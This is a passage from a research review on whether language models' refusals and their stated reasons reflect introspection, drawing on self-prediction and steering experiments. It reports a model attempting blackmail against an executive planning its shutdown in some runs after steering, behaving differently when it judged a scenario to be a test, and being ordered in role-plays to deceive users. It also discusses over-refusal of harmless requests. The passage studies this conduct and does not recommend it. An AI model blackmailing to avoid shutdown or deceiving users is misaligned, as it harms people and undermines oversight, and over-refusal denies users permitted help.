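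Accuracy also depends on how often a model refuses and on any bias towards predicting refusal. Gondil therefore calculated a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of refused requests for which the model predicted a refusal, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted one. The function z converts each rate to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and d' is the difference between the two positions. The published figures for Sonnet 4 imply a hit rate of about 98.5 percent and a false alarm rate of about 9 percent, which convert to 2.17 and −1.34, so d' is 3.51. Llama had the lowest accuracy but still scored 3.29, because it distinguished refused from answered requests well but predicted refusal too often. Among requests that it consistently answered,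 only 68.7 percent of its predictions were right.

Errors were most common for requests that Gondil had rated "likely harmful". Sonnet 4 was wrong on 20.7 percent of these and on 9.0 percent of those rated "borderline". The borderline requests were easier because models almost never refused them. Gondil reports that models refused 0.3 percent of borderline requests and 57 percent of "likely harmful" ones.

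Weapons were a difficult topic, with accuracies of 85.6 to 91.9 percent, while the Claude models were right on 98.9 to 100 percent of hate speech requests. Gondil suggests that weapons are harder because legitimate and harmful uses overlap. GPT-5.2 did worse on hate speech (82.2 percent) and fraud (84.4 percent) than on weapons, although the paper calls weapons the hardest topic for every model.

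Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 percent, and concludes that models are rarely ambivalent. But each rate normally comes from three replies, one to each wording, so it can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, and almost no request could have fallen in that range even if models were often ambivalent.

### What accurate prediction can rest on

Gondil takes the high accuracy as a sign that safety training creates representations of harm that a model can consult by introspection. But the prediction prompt contains the whole request, so the model could predict a refusal by judging whether the request is harmful enough. This would not require introspection, since any reader could use the request to make a prediction in the same way.

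By a rough calculation, a rule that predicts refusal for requests at the top two levels of harm and compliance for the rest would be right about 93 percent of the time, the same as Sonnet 4. This assumes that the model refuses everything at the highest level, nothing at the two lowest, and the shares that Gondil reports at the two levels between. Sonnet 4 did better than the rule on "likely harmful" requests, where the rule would be wrong 43 percent of the time, and worse on borderline ones. It must therefore have used more detailed information than the harm level, but that information could still have come from the request.

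Sonnet 4's errors also fit this explanation. It wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and an answer only three times, as one would expect if it detected harm in requests that it went on to answer.

A model's predictions about its own refusals may also come from general knowledge of AI assistants. Training text contains many examples of assistants refusing, so a model could be predicting what a typical assistant would do. This might explain why Llama expected to refuse many requests that it then answered. Gondil asked models only about themselves. A researcher could test this explanation by also asking the same model to predict a typical assistant's behaviour and comparing the two sets of predictions.

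A comparison with a second model would test both explanations. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with privileged access to its own state should describe that state better than another model given the same outside information. The study applied this standard to sampling temperature by comparing a model's judgement of the temperature used to generate its own sentence with the judgements of other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence.

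The comparison matters because a model can predict its own behaviour well without special access to itself. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, reported that models can learn about themselves by introspection, but found that a model predicted its own sycophancy no better than another model did. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained to predict its own sycophantic behaviour, was right 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4o, trained to predict the same Llama model, was right 76.5 percent of the time.

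Gondil reports no such comparison for refusals. Since all four models predicted and answered the same requests, the existing data would allow a rough one. If GPT-5.2's predictions matched Claude's refusals as well as Claude's own predictions did, there would be little reason to credit Claude with introspection. Another check would be to test whether the harm ratings predict refusals as well as the direct predictions do. Gondil reports only that these ratings were the best predictor of errors, with a correlation of 0.27.

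Gondil also made no internal measurements. In an open model, a researcher could remove the refusal direction, so that the model answered harmful requests, and then ask it to predict its behaviour. If it still predicted a refusal, it would be relying on the request or on general knowledge. If it correctly predicted that it would answer, that would be better evidence that it has access to its own state. But the removal might also make the model more likely to answer yes to any question, so the researcher would need to ask both "Will you refuse?" and "Will you answer?"

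Even a model that could foresee all its refusals might be wrong about the reasons for them.

### Testing a stated reason

To test whether a model's stated reason caused its refusal, a researcher has to change the supposed cause and observe both the refusal and the explanation. If the model refuses because it recognises harm, weakening its representation of harm should make refusal less likely. If it still refuses for some other reason, an accurate explanation should no longer mention harm. No known study has run this test directly on refusals, though several experiments cover part of it.

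Steering can change the reason a model gives for refusing. As described earlier, Joad and colleagues could make Gemma 2 9B stress that it was not human by adding the direction for refusals of that kind. In another experiment, on 50 harmful requests, the steered model still refused almost every time, so they could compare its reasons while the outcome stayed nearly constant. These experiments show that stated reasons can depend on the model's internal state, but they don't show that the reasons in ordinary refusals are correct.

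When Joad and colleagues removed openly harmful words from a request but kept its structure, the model gave a different reason for refusing. This is weak evidence that the stated reason is the real cause, because a model that made up its reasons after reading the request would change them too. A better test would use a refusal whose real cause differs from the one the request suggests.

Arditi and colleagues produced such refusals by adding the refusal direction. Gemma 7B, for example, wrote that yoga could be dangerous. If the direction represents danger, the model described its altered state accurately, although it was wrong about yoga. If the direction only promotes refusal, the danger was a made-up reason for the refusal. Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task favours the second interpretation, because adding a refusal direction mostly did not make models say that a harmless request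 could cause harm. But Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2 and Llama 3, and the direction in Gemma may differ.

In the refusal that Chen and Lindsey studied, the model treated a question about detecting a dangerous device as a request to create one. The reason it gave also looks made up.

#### Reports and behaviour can use different information

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied how Claude models put their internal states into words. Some of their methods and results bear on whether refusal text reports what caused the refusal, though their main experiments do not test explanations for refusing harmful requests. For each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, they estimated the direction in the model's internal state that, on average, makes the model more likely to output it, immediately or later.

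In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said French when asked to name the language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It therefore relied on different representations for the two tasks. The same could be true of refusals, with one representation of a request producing the refusal and another producing the explanation.

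The researchers also found that when a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, directions for "unsafe" and "dangerous" were prominent in the model's state while it was still reading the message. A model can therefore assess danger early, in a form that it could later put into words, but the finding doesn't show that it uses that assessment when it explains a refusal.

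Models will also argue for choices they didn't make. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then began its reply for it by selecting the option it had not preferred. The model argued for that option in 88 percent of cases. It defended the supplied opening in only 3 percent of cases when the opening contained a factual error or attributed an obviously wrong preference to someone else. A similar experiment could begin the reply to a harmless request with a refusal, then check whether the model claimed that the request was harmful.

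#### Changing a reason and watching the behaviour

Gurnee and colleagues came closest to the full test in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. In 71 percent of them, it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", that share fell to 3 percent. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the others, it still declined, citing ethical principles.

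The model's stated belief that it was being tested therefore affected its behaviour, but in most runs it would have declined without that belief. A stated reason can be one of several real causes, in which case removing it may change the explanation far more often than the outcome. The model gave its reasons before acting in this scenario, so the result may not apply to reasons given after a refusal.

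Another of their experiments more closely links the principles a model can state to its behaviour. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain relevant ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions, in role-plays where its instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mainly because it more often refused the order and told the user about it. Removing directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.23. Representations related to the principles it had learned to state evidently helped cause its refusals, though the same removal also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48.

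### A harmless request refused as harmful

Over-refusal is a good way to test whether a model's explanation for refusing matches the cause. Llama 3 declined to explain how to "sever my employment with a company". Suppose it said the request was harmful while its harm signal was low, as it was for most of the refused harmless requests in Zhao and colleagues' study. This would suggest that something else caused the refusal and that the claim of harm came afterwards. It would not be conclusive, because about a fifth of those requests in Llama 3 had states closer to the harmful group, and for them an explanation that mentioned harm might describe the model's state correctly.

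Replacing "sever" with "end" would test whether the verb caused the refusal. If the model then answered, the harm it had cited would poorly explain the refusal, unless "sever" had also raised the harm signal. The researcher could also measure the signal after the model had written "I can't". If the signal was low throughout the prompt and rose only after those words, the model probably came to represent the request as harmful because it had begun to refuse.

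The harmfulness and refusal directions allow a more controlled comparison, because adding either one can make Llama 3 refuse most harmless requests. If explanations report causes, refusals produced with the harmfulness direction should mention harm more often than those produced with the refusal direction. If both mention harm equally often, beginning to refuse is probably enough to make the model talk about harm.
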